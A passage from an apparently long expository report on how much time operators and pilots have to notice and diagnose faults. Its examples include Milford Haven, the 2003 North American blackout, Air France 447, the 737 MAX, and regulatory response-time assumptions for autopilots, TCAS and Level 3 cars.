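In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, found the same fault much faster than the Three Mile Island crew did. A relief valve stuck open, and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. They too had interfered with the emergency pumps because the pressurizer level was rising. The reactor was at 9 percent power, compared with 97 percent at Three Mile Island, and the event had no serious consequences. According to the President's Commission, an engineer at the manufacturer and an official at the NRC both warned in writing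 about what could happen if it happened again, but nobody sent the plants instructions.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of Sunday, July 24, 1994, lightning disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and started a fire that shut one of them down. During the morning, operators shut down every unit at the neighboring Pembroke Cracking Company except the one that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours after the trouble began, that unit released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon liquid and vapor, which exploded.

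HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, describes how the release came about:

1. A control valve at the outlet of a vessel stayed shut while the control system showed it as open.
2. Pumps kept feeding liquid into the vessel until it was full.
3. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas.
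4. It filled the flare drum, a vessel that is supposed to catch small amounts of liquid before the gas reaches the flare.
5. Liquid broke through into the drum's outlet pipe, which failed.
6. The vapor found a source of ignition about 110 meters away.

As at Three Mile Island, the operators had a false reading of one valve and true readings of its effects. Liquid was going into the vessel and none was coming out, which only a blocked outlet or a leak could explain. To notice this, an operator had to compare flows at several points, but HSE found that the screens gave no overview of the process. The Texas City operator had the same difficulty 11 years later, because the flows into and out of the unit were on separate screens.

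The two operators did not respond in time to an alarm for a high level in the flare drum, most likely because there were so many other alarms. In the last 10.7 minutes there were 275, or one every 2.3 seconds. At 19 seconds per alarm, the professionals' best speed in the Louisiana State experiment, the two operators could have answered about 67. An alarm that did not stand out therefore had about a one in four chance of being answered.

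Even a prompt response to the flare drum alarm might not have been enough. The drum was the last vessel in the chain, so its alarm showed only where the liquid had ended up. To find the fault, an operator would still have had to trace the liquid back to a valve that the screen showed as open.

The operators could have stopped the feed without a diagnosis, which would have stopped the flow of liquid to the flare whatever the cause. HSE lists the attempts to keep the unit running among the failures. In the time-budget condition, *u*, the time to understand, is close to zero for a crew that shuts down when it cannot explain what it sees. But shutting down loses production each time the upset turns out to be harmless, and the lightning storm had already stopped most of the site, so operators had reason to want to keep the last unit running.

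### The 2003 blackout

FirstEnergy, an electric utility in northern Ohio, ran its part of the grid from a control room where software raised an alarm whenever a line or other important equipment changed state. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm software stalled. The computers kept collecting accurate data, but no more alarms appeared, and FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that the software had failed.

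Over the next two hours the utility lost its most important lines to trees that had grown too tall. As each line failed, its power shifted to the others.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | | Last valid alarm |
| 2:27 | A line shared with a neighboring utility, AEP, trips and switches back on | No alarm |
| 2:32 | | AEP calls about the trip; operators have seen nothing |
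| 3:05 | First major line fails | No alarm |
| 3:19 | | AEP calls again, with confirmation from its equipment; operators see no problem |
| 3:32 | Second major line fails | No alarm |
| 3:35–3:36 | | Two power plants and the regional grid coordinator, MISO, call about disturbances or an overload |
| 3:41 | The line shared with AEP fails for good | No alarm |
| 3:42 | | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
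| 3:45 | | Shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 3:56 | | Another coordinator warns of an overload; operators think AEP has the problem |
| 4:06 | Overloaded Sammis-Star line shuts off | The cascade begins |

Eighty-eight minutes passed between the last alarm and the first evidence that an operator suspected the alarm system. During that time, the operators judged callers' reports by whether an alarm had appeared. When AEP reported the trip for the second time, they replied in effect that they had no alarm and therefore no trouble. Meyer calls this reliance. It had usually worked for them, because a working alarm system would have shown the trip.

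The operators could have checked the position of every breaker, which was still in their own computer. When AEP reported that the shared line had gone out for good, one of them looked and found the breakers open. But without alarms, an operator had to search through many screens to find a change, and while the servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds could take up to 59. Wall charts kept scrolling, with the last valid reading drawn as a flat line. The room had no grid map that might have shown which lines were out.

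The calls also reached different operators, who seldom told each other what callers had said. One worked across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log. Any single call could be explained by a fault on somebody else's system, but four or five together were much harder to dismiss.

FirstEnergy's computer staff did get automatic pages when the main server failed at 2:41 and when its backup failed at 2:54. They restarted the main server by 3:08, saw from its diagnostics that every program was running, and believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in.

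An analyst at MISO, which was responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's grid, had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid, fixed an error in its data, and gone to lunch without switching them back on. A second error then kept the program from working until after 3:30. MISO received signals that breakers had opened on the first major line to fail, but its operators had to look up which line a breaker belonged to, and they did not discover that this line was out until that evening.

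### How much time the blackout left

After the first major line failed at 3:05, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under the rules to make the grid secure against the loss of another, but the second line failed 26 minutes later. Even operators who knew about the first failure immediately could have followed the rule and still not been ready for the second.

FirstEnergy's operators would still have had time to prevent the blackout by cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron, so that the remaining lines carried less power. Investigators' simulations indicate that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 3:41 p.m. would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service. Just before that line shut off at 4:06 p.m., the operators would have had to cut 1,500 megawatts, about an eighth of the company's load.

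When the operator reported the computer problem at 3:42, 24 minutes remained until the Sammis-Star line shut off. The usable time was probably shorter, since the investigators also thought that a large load cut might already have been too late by 3:46, which would leave 4 minutes. FirstEnergy could switch off few of its customers remotely and had to send people out to disconnect the rest, so carrying out the decision (*x* in the condition) would have taken much of the available time in either case. The company had no automatic system for cutting load, and nobody gave the order to do it.

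After the Sammis-Star line went out, the cascade spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. Within about 6 minutes, low voltages and large power swings had begun to break the grid apart. Operators who had misunderstood the state of the grid for an hour and a half could not have worked out what was happening in those 6 minutes, and by then cutting load could no longer stop the spread.

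An alarm telling the operators that their alarm system had failed would have helped far more than faster responses from them. If it had sounded at 2:14, they would have had 51 minutes to arrange another way of watching the grid before the first major line failed, and almost two hours before the cascade.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On April 28, 2025, a cascade blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it to fast voltage increases and generators disconnecting one after another, a kind of cascade that had never before caused a blackout on the continental European grid (*28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

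The first generators disconnected at 12:32 and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation's account of the association's final report. Spain and Portugal were completely separated electrically from the rest of Europe at 12:33:23, according to an earlier report by the same investigators, quoted in Enlit, another trade publication. If the first generators disconnected no earlier than 12:32:00, the two events were at most 83 seconds apart.

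Stanton and Baber estimate that even a single alarm takes 17 to 90 seconds to deal with. In Spain, a controller would have faced a pattern of events that no controller in continental Europe had seen before, while more generators were disconnecting. People could realistically influence the outcome only before 12:32, through how they ran the grid and prepared it for voltage changes. ENTSO-E's recommendations mainly concern that earlier period, and include stronger operating practices, better monitoring of system behaviour and closer coordination between companies.

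People had no time to think during the collapse but plenty during the recovery, which took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

### Whether the operators were too slow

| Accident | Missing or misleading signal | Time to notice trouble | Time to find or fix the cause | Time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Light showed a command, not the valve's position | Seconds | 2 h 22 min | None |
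| Milford Haven | Valve shown as open was shut | Little; the storm was obvious | Not found in about 5 hours | None |
| 2003 blackout | Alarm system stopped silently | 18 min to the first outside call | 88 min to suspect the alarm system | 4 to 24 min |
| Spain and Portugal | Voltage rose in a way new to the grid | Part of 90 s | No time to look for it | None |

The crew at Three Mile Island took its first action within 13 seconds, although people often conclude from such accidents that the operators were too slow to react. Halving the time the crew took to notice that something was wrong would have saved only a few seconds of the 142 minutes that passed before somebody closed the block valve. The operators at Milford Haven also knew from early morning that the plant was not running normally, but they didn't know why one vessel kept filling.

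The blackout is harder to classify. If AEP's call at 2:32 counts as the alert, the operators were alerted after 18 minutes and took another 70 to suspect their own equipment, so diagnosis took four-fifths of the time. If only an alarm from their own system counts, no alert came and all 88 minutes were noticing time. The first reading is more useful for prevention, because the operators had the information and dismissed it. But comparing them with crews who had a working alarm system would be unfair.

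Operators in all three control rooms were slow to understand what was happening, and they were partly responsible for the delay. The President's Commission found that the Three Mile Island crew made improper decisions, but it also called their training deficient and some of their procedures inadequate. FirstEnergy's operators did not run the analysis that would have shown how close the grid was to its limits, but they had no simulator training for emergencies and had never been through a major disturbance.

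The misleading signals called for remedies such as an indicator driven by the valve itself, or a second measurement that operators could compare with the first. Practice at reacting quickly would not have corrected these problems. Sensors can also fail, so operators still need a habit of asking what else they should see if a reading is true. For example, the pipe should cool after a relief valve closes, and there should be flow through an open outlet.

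### What hindsight leaves out

Investigators know which signals mattered, but the Three Mile Island crew had to pick the hot pipe and the wet sump out of more than 100 alarms while also dealing with the two closed valves in the backup water supply. The closed valves had no significant effect on the outcome, but nobody could know this at the time. FirstEnergy's operators received false leads as well as true ones. At 3:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a fault on a major line but named the wrong line, and the operators checked that one and found power still flowing through it.

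People outside the control room made similar mistakes with better information. A minute after calling FirstEnergy at 3:19, AEP dismissed its own equipment's record of the trip as a fluke. When several trained people discount the same kind of evidence, it is more likely that the signal looked weak at the time than that they were careless.

It is also harder to establish when a person understood something than when a line failed. FirstEnergy's operators' log has a 2:14 entry about the loss of alarms. The operator may have written it then and told nobody, or may have written it later and backdated it to the last known alarm. If the operator wrote it at 2:14, one person noticed immediately and the 88 minutes measure a failure to pass the news on.

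NERC oversaw the reliability of the North American grid. Its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act rather than to the failed alarm software or the trees. This is a sound way to assign responsibility, because people can trim trees and test software. It explains less about the timing, since the same operators would probably have known about the first lost line within seconds if their alarms had worked.

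Accident reports also leave out most cases in which people succeeded. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before without a blackout, and Davis-Besse's operators closed their valve in time. These accidents show that a diagnosis can take hours. To find out how often it does, an investigator would also have to time the many upsets that ended without damage, which leave far fewer records.

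## Startle, surprise and automation warnings in the cockpit

Pilots who lose control of an airliner usually have a few minutes at most, compared with the almost two hours the crew at Three Mile Island had to correct a wrong diagnosis. The pilots must also keep flying while they work out what is wrong. Accident reports often attribute their mistakes to startle or surprise. These reactions have different causes and last for different lengths of time, though many people in aviation use the two words interchangeably.

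### Startle and surprise

Startle is an involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a bang or a flash. The reflex usually begins within a tenth of a second, according to *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026). The eyes blink, the shoulders rise and the elbows bend. If the threat persists, a stress response follows, in which heartbeat and breathing speed up.

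Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. It can occur without an intense stimulus, and even when something fails to happen. Someone who knows that a balloon is about to burst may still be startled when it does, without being surprised. A pilot who finds that the autopilot has quietly leveled off too early is surprised but not startled.

Pilots report surprise much more often than startle. A search of voluntary US incident reports from 1994 to 2013 found 902 cases of surprise and 134 of startle (cited in Diarra and colleagues, 2023, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*). Only 37 percent of the startle cases involved an intense stimulus, so many of the others were probably surprise.

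| Effect | Reported duration |
|---|---|
| Startle reflex | Under 1 s if mild, up to 1.5 s if strong |
| Disruption of simple tasks after startle | 0.1 to 3 s |
| Disruption of complex movements after startle | Up to 10 s |
| Poorer performance on mental tasks after startle | Often given as 30 s, sometimes 60 s |
| Interruption by a simple surprise in the laboratory | About 1 s |
| Replacing a wrong understanding | No known limit |

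The first three durations come from *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Dutch aerospace research center NLR for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator.

### Whether startle impairs people for 30 seconds

People in aviation often say that a startled pilot thinks poorly for 30 seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a speaker named Gillen, citing other people's research, said in a talk that a strong startle could impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. Diarra and colleagues give a range of 30 to 60 seconds, citing four studies, three of which date from 1969 or 1970.

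The figure has some basis in experiments. In a 1958 experiment, people did worse on a visual matching task for up to 31 seconds after a startling stimulus, but they could still do the task. A pilot who is somewhat slower at a mental task for half a minute may still be able to fly.

Thirty seconds is not a safe upper limit either, because people in a laboratory know that a loud noise is harmless. NLR points out that stress can last as long as a situation stays threatening and unclear. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a harmless noise can affect a demanding mental task, but there is little evidence that a flight crew recovers in that time.

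### Replacing a wrong understanding under stress

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, offer a model of how startle and surprise combine. Its central idea is the frame, a store of knowledge about a type of situation. A pilot's active frame guides what they expect, where they look and what they do. The model describes these steps:

1. The pilot perceives something that does not fit the active frame.
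2. If the mismatch is large enough, the pilot is surprised.
3. A fast appraisal of the threat may set off startle and stress.
4. In a slower appraisal, the pilot looks for the cause and adjusts the frame or replaces it with another, which is called reframing.
5. The pilot acts on the new frame and sees whether the results fit it.

Stress makes the fourth step harder. It draws attention to whatever is most striking and takes up working memory that the pilot needs to compare explanations. It also makes the pilot more likely to adopt a frame that comes easily to mind, perhaps because of a recent experience, even if it fits only partly. The pilot may also lose the old frame without finding a new one, and then has nothing to guide the search for information.

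If an airliner starts to shake at high altitude, the pilot may think it is flying too fast and raise the nose to slow it down. But if the aircraft is stalling, meaning its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, raising the nose makes the stall worse. The shaking then continues, which can seem to confirm that the aircraft is still flying too fast.

In the time-budget condition, reframing is part of *u*, the time to understand. The model explains why *u* can be much longer than any startle reaction, but it does not predict how many seconds a pilot will need.

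### Automation surprise

The human factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied automation surprises, in which an aircraft's automation does something the crew did not expect. The pilots ask what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

The cause is often the system's mode, the setting that determines how it interprets an input. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The same knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode, and the aircraft was in the rate mode, where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. That was about four times the intended rate, since a 3.3-degree descent at approach speed would have been roughly 800 feet per minute.

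The Strasbourg crew had confused two modes and apparently never noticed the fast descent, so they missed the surprise that might have made them look for an explanation. Being surprised is therefore often better than not noticing. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman et al., 2017) cites surveys and incident data suggesting that automation surprises are fairly common and mostly harmless.

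### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) tested whether pilots can apply their training when an emergency differs from the ones they practiced. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the society that published the experiment, reports that 18 active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came as they did in training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in forms they had not met before.

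Landman and colleagues add that the pilots took longer to respond to unexpected events, but note that Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. An emergency in an unfamiliar form may also be harder to recognize.

Landman and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the effect of surprise. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours, practiced recovering from stalls in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise. Half of them had the surprise first.

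- *Anticipated stall*: the researchers told the pilot that a stall would come when the aircraft crossed a landmark after 3 minutes.
- *Surprise stall*: the pilot believed that the next part of the session was about illusions of motion. Just before the landmark, the researchers asked for a rating on a sickness scale beside the throttles, so that the pilot looked away from the instruments as the stall began.

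The researchers scored whether pilots switched off the automatic throttle early, began by lowering the nose, avoided pulling up again too hard or too soon, and used the pitch trim, which reduces the force needed on the controls. Fourteen of the 20 pilots met fewer of these four criteria when surprised, and five of them met three fewer. The other six met the same number both times. All 20 pilots recovered without a dangerous loss of height.

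Heart rate rose by about 14 beats per minute in both conditions, and the pilots did not report significantly more anxiety when surprised. This suggests that surprise harmed performance without adding much stress, as the model would predict if reframing itself takes effort. But the pilots rated the surprise stall as more startling, and they saw the problem later because they had been looking away from the instruments. The experiment is therefore better evidence that surprise reduces accuracy than that it delays responses by any particular amount.

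### Separating startle from surprise

Chen and colleagues measured how much spare attention pilots had after an event. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight scenarios alone in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft. While flying, they heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. They rated their startle and surprise after each scenario.

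| Event | Startle (1–5) | Surprise (1–5) | Extra reaction time | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s | 30 |
| Cargo shifts and the nose rises | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 s | 13 |
| One wing flap fails to extend | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.33 s | 13 |
| False stall warning | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s | 10 |
| Main flight display goes black | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s | 2 |
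| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s | 2 |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s | 5 |
| Normal landing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.09 s | 2 |

The last two columns compare each scenario with the pilot's performance on the runway before the flight.

After allowing for differences between pilots and scenarios, Chen and colleagues found that pilots reacted 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on the startle scale. Going from the bottom to the top of the scale would add about 0.2 seconds. Surprise had no separate effect on reaction time.

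The engine failure slowed pilots more than the lightning strike did, although they found the lightning more startling. Having to control the aircraft probably slowed them more than being startled did. The false stall warning required no action, but it kept sounding, and pilots slowed almost as much after it as after the problems that required action. A persistent alarm may take up attention that a pilot needs to find its cause.

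The results also bear on the claim about 30 seconds, because startle alone did not steadily impair pilots for half a minute. Chen and colleagues tested pilots' reactions for 28 seconds after each event. Reactions soon returned to normal after the lightning strike and the display failure. They stayed slower for the whole period after the three events that needed manual control, but the pilots were also busier.

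The average reaction time excludes missing answers, so it leaves out moments when pilots were too busy to answer at all. A slower click is also weak evidence of how long the pilot needed to work out what had failed, which is where surprise should matter most according to the model.

Chen and colleagues compare their experiment with a laboratory experiment published in 2025, in which 45 people did a computer task resembling a pilot's work. One group heard a loud noise they had been told to expect, another saw the screen's colors reverse without warning, and a third experienced both at once. Surprise alone made people sweat more but did not measurably harm performance. After the noise, people made more mistakes following radio instructions and looked at fewer parts of the screen. The third group also steered less accurately, and their heart rate stayed raised for longer.

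The surprise in that experiment was mild because the reversed colors did not change what people had to do. The next fault came 2 seconds later, when a brief interruption may already have passed. The groups exposed to only one stimulus did not differ significantly in their radio mistakes. The results are consistent with startle briefly disrupting performance, but they cannot show that surprise is harmless when a person has to replace a wrong diagnosis.

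### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The times below come from the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control |
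| About 2 s | One of the two copilots takes the controls, and soon raises the nose |
| About 5 s | Stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 46 s | Stall warning sounds again and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min | Speed readings are correct again |
| About 1 min 37 s | Captain returns from a rest break |
| 4 min 23 s | Aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard |

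One copilot took control almost immediately, and the other noticed the lost speed readings within seconds. But the crew never identified the stall or carried out the recovery maneuver, which begins with lowering the nose.

The BEA thought that startle played a major part in the first destabilizing actions. NLR suggests that stress may even have led the pilot to pull on the control without realizing it, though this is an assumption. Startle explains the following minutes much less well. Even if it had impaired the crew for a full minute, they would have had more than three minutes left, though the usable time was shorter because the aircraft was losing height quickly and had become much harder to recover.

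The warnings also made reframing difficult. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) recounts the BEA's conclusion that the successive failure messages did not help the crew identify the blocked tubes or the right procedure. The stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had become too low for the system to treat its readings as valid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning returned, so lowering the nose could seem to have caused the stall.

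### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS to improve its handling at high angles of attack (steep angles between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. If the pilots corrected it with the trim switches on the control wheel and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again after 5 seconds.

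Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would easily recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement, act immediately to counter it and follow a memorized procedure if it continued. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The procedure includes setting two switches to "cutout", which disconnects the stabilizer's electric motor. According to the NTSB, Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement.

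A real sensor failure also set off other alerts. On three MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. These alerts began at take-off, before MCAS first moved the stabilizer. When it did, the pilots had to notice an additional problem that none of the alerts indicated.

| Flight | Recorded response | Outcome |
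|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, October 28, 2018 | Crew countered several movements, then used the cutout switches; turned them back on, saw the problem return and cut the power again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Crew countered more than 20 movements over 6 minutes, but not the last few fully | Crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | Captain partly countered the first movement and stopped the second; crew then used the cutout switches | Crashed 6 minutes after take-off, killing 157 |

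The first movement on the Ethiopian flight lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to counter it about 3 seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the call to use the cutout switches came about 35 seconds after the movement began. This was the right step in the procedure, but the stabilizer was still out of position and the crew had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The data suggest that they later turned the stabilizer's power back on, perhaps to correct its position, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

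The Lion Air 610 crew responded promptly many times. Each correction countered the system's latest movement but didn't prevent another, and the crew never disconnected the motor.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator. The pilot described the result as catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing withheld this test finding from the FAA. One pilot's response time cannot establish how long a typical crew would take, but it was a clear reason to doubt the assumption that pilots would respond immediately.

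The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight solved the problem, but they used the cutout switches only after several movements, a delay the assumption did not account for. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

### What training achieves

NLR and the airline KLM developed a technique for pilots to use after a startle or surprise. It has three steps, named after a maneuver for regaining control of an aircraft:

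- *Unload*: sit back, breathe deeply and check on the other pilot.
- *Roll*: call out what the instruments show, without interpreting it yet.
- *Power*: decide what to do.

Airline pilots faced one emergency before training, a second after a classroom lesson and a third after simulator practice. Complete results exist for 19 of the pilots.

| Behavior | Before training | After the classroom | After the simulator |
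|---|---|---|---|
| Called out observations before interpreting them | 8 of 19 | 13 | 16 |
| Checked on the other pilot | 4 of 19 | 11 | 13 |
| Stayed calm, without sudden actions | 17 of 19 | 17 | 15 |

Only the improvement in calling out observations was statistically significant. This improvement is useful because a crew that states the facts first is less likely to settle on the wrong explanation. But the emergency was different each time and the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or an easier scenario. The instructors also looked for behavior that the course had just taught, which doesn't show whether pilots solved the problem sooner.

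Using the technique in real flights proved harder. Right after the course, 28 of 44 pilots said they would use it. Of the 18 who answered a questionnaire two months later, half had experienced a startle or surprise since the course, and only one had used the technique to control their emotions. Seven had used it in other circumstances and found it calming. NLR recommends repeating the training because the technique is hard to remember during a startle or surprise.

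Landman's group tested a similar checklist with 12 pilots and compared them with 12 who had the same training without the checklist. The checklist improved later decisions but seemed to interfere with the first response, partly because pilots tended to begin it too early. Pausing to think helps only if the aircraft is under control and there is time.

The group also tested whether varied practice helps pilots recognize new problems. Ten pilots practiced failures in changing circumstances and without warning, while another ten practiced the same responses in a predictable order. The pilots who had varied practice applied their skills better in a new situation. The study had only 20 pilots, so the evidence is limited, but it addresses the weakness that Casner's team found in predictable drills. No course can rehearse every emergency, and Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue in *Relevant Research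 Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (2022) that checklists cannot cover the growing number of states an automated aircraft can be in.

### What regulators have changed

After Air France 447, regulators added startle and surprise to pilot training. The FAA's 2015 guidance encourages instructors to surprise pilots in the simulator. EASA added the subject to its training requirements for teamwork and decision-making in 2016, and for recovering from a loss of control in 2018 and 2019. Simulators remain a limited substitute because pilots expect something to go wrong in them.

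The response to the first MAX crash also relied on pilots. On November 7, 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the fault to the flight manual and to tell crews to leave the switches on cutout. After the Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later, regulators grounded the MAX, and the NTSB recommended that manufacturers test their assumptions about how pilots respond with all the alerts a failure can produce. It also asked the FAA to require systems that show crews which action matters most.

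In November 2020, the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again with a redesigned MCAS. The new version compares two sensors, does not activate if they disagree, and moves the stabilizer only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. A month later, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times.

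## How safety rules decide how much time to allow a person

A 2020 US law on realistic pilot response times addressed when a designer may count on a person to step in, a question that arises in every hazardous industry. Some regulators set a delay that the machine must be able to withstand. Others make companies time their own staff, or require an automatic response because nobody could act fast enough.

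### Autopilot failures

*14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, a U.S. regulation, requires that an autopilot fault not cause a hazardous change in an airliner's flight path, assuming that the pilot starts to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), a guide for manufacturers, gives that period in seconds. The guide is still active, now titled *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*.

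In a certification test, engineers simulate a fault under the worst combination of weight, speed, altitude and other conditions. The test pilot knows about the fault and could correct it at once, so the FAA requires a wait. The wait is the time an ordinary pilot flying on instruments would need to recognize the problem, normally at least 1 second for a sudden fault, followed by a reaction time.

| Phase of flight | Reaction time after recognition |
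|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent or holding | 3 s |
| Maneuvering | 1 s |
| Approach | 1 s |
| Last part of the landing, below about 80 feet | None |

In cruise, the aircraft must tolerate a sudden fault for about 4 seconds. The pilot must then be able to return to normal flight without a dangerous maneuver. Manufacturers use the height lost in tests of these faults to set the lowest altitude at which pilots may use the autopilot.

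The test shows what the aircraft can withstand but doesn't measure how fast pilots respond. The FAA allows less time on approach because it expects pilots to be watching closely. That is plausible, but it means the FAA assumes the fastest response where the aircraft has the least height to lose. Slow faults are harder to fit into this scheme. The FAA accepts that a gradual roll in cruise may go unnoticed for a long time unless an alert draws attention to it.

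### Five seconds to avoid a collision

TCAS II warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft. If it predicts that another aircraft will come too close, it issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". According to an FAA booklet on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, the calculations assume that the pilot starts the maneuver within 5 seconds and that the aircraft then accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until it is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If a stronger or reversed command follows, the assumed response time is 2.5 seconds.

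Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and only one of them responds, by climbing. The height it gains before they meet is

*h* = *v*(*T* − *r*) − *v*²/2*a*

where *T* is the warning time, *r* is the pilot's response time, *v* is the climb rate (25 feet per second) and *a* is the acceleration (8 feet per second squared). With 25 seconds' warning and a 5-second response, the gain is 25 × 20 − 39, or 461 feet. The system aims for 350 feet at that altitude. The next table gives the same calculation for other altitudes.

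| Altitude | Warning time | Separation wanted | Height gained with a 5 s response | Latest response that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 15 s | 300 ft | 211 ft | 1.4 s |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 20 s | 300 ft | 336 ft | 6.4 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 25 s | 350 ft | 461 ft | 9.4 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 30 s | 400 ft | 586 ft | 12.4 s |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 35 s | 600 ft | 711 ft | 9.4 s |

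In most of these cases the pilot has some seconds to spare. Near the ground, a pilot who responds as assumed gains too little height to avoid the other aircraft. The rest of the separation has to come from an existing difference in altitude or from the other aircraft, which will move the opposite way if it also has the system and its pilot complies. Designers could make the system warn earlier, but it would then protect a larger volume of airspace and could give more unnecessary alerts.

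Responding too weakly is worse than responding slightly late. At 5,000 to 10,000 feet, a pilot who starts on time but climbs at only 750 feet per minute gains 240 feet. A pilot who climbs at the full rate would have to start almost 9 seconds late to gain only that much.

### How often pilots follow the advisories

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) checked these assumptions against 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. It examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and judged them by two methods.

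| Method | Followed correctly after 8 s | After 12 s |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft must have reached the required vertical speed | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Allows 5 s to respond, plus time to accelerate | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The first method is too strict at 8 seconds, because a pilot who is climbing when told to descend can respond exactly as the designers assume and still fail it. By the second method, another 31.4 percent of pilots were maneuvering in the right direction at 8 seconds, but too slowly or too gently. Pilots did worst on commands to climb or descend, following no more than 33 percent correctly by either method at any of the times checked. They also responded incorrectly to more than half of the reversed and strengthened commands, which give them the least time to respond.

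The radar data came in 4-second steps, so the study can't give exact response times. It also did not examine why pilots failed to comply, and some may have had the other aircraft in sight. Even so, a safety calculation that assumes every pilot responds correctly will overstate the protection the system gives.

One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the maneuver. Airbus Safety First's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews of the A350 and A380, which have this function, left the autopilot on in 91 percent of resolution advisories. That figure measures how willing crews were to use the autopilot, not how many conflicts it resolved. Just over 30 percent of Airbus's A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function switched on at the time, although others needed only activation. Another Airbus function prevents some advisories by slowing the climb or descent as an aircraft nears its assigned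 altitude. Airbus sells both functions.

### Ten seconds for a driver

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 cars that keep their lane by themselves. It originally limited them to 60 kilometers per hour. Since an amendment that took effect in January 2023, the limit has been 130 for cars that can also change lanes to reach a safe stopping place. After a takeover request, the car must follow this sequence:

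| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stops any video on its own displays and keeps driving |
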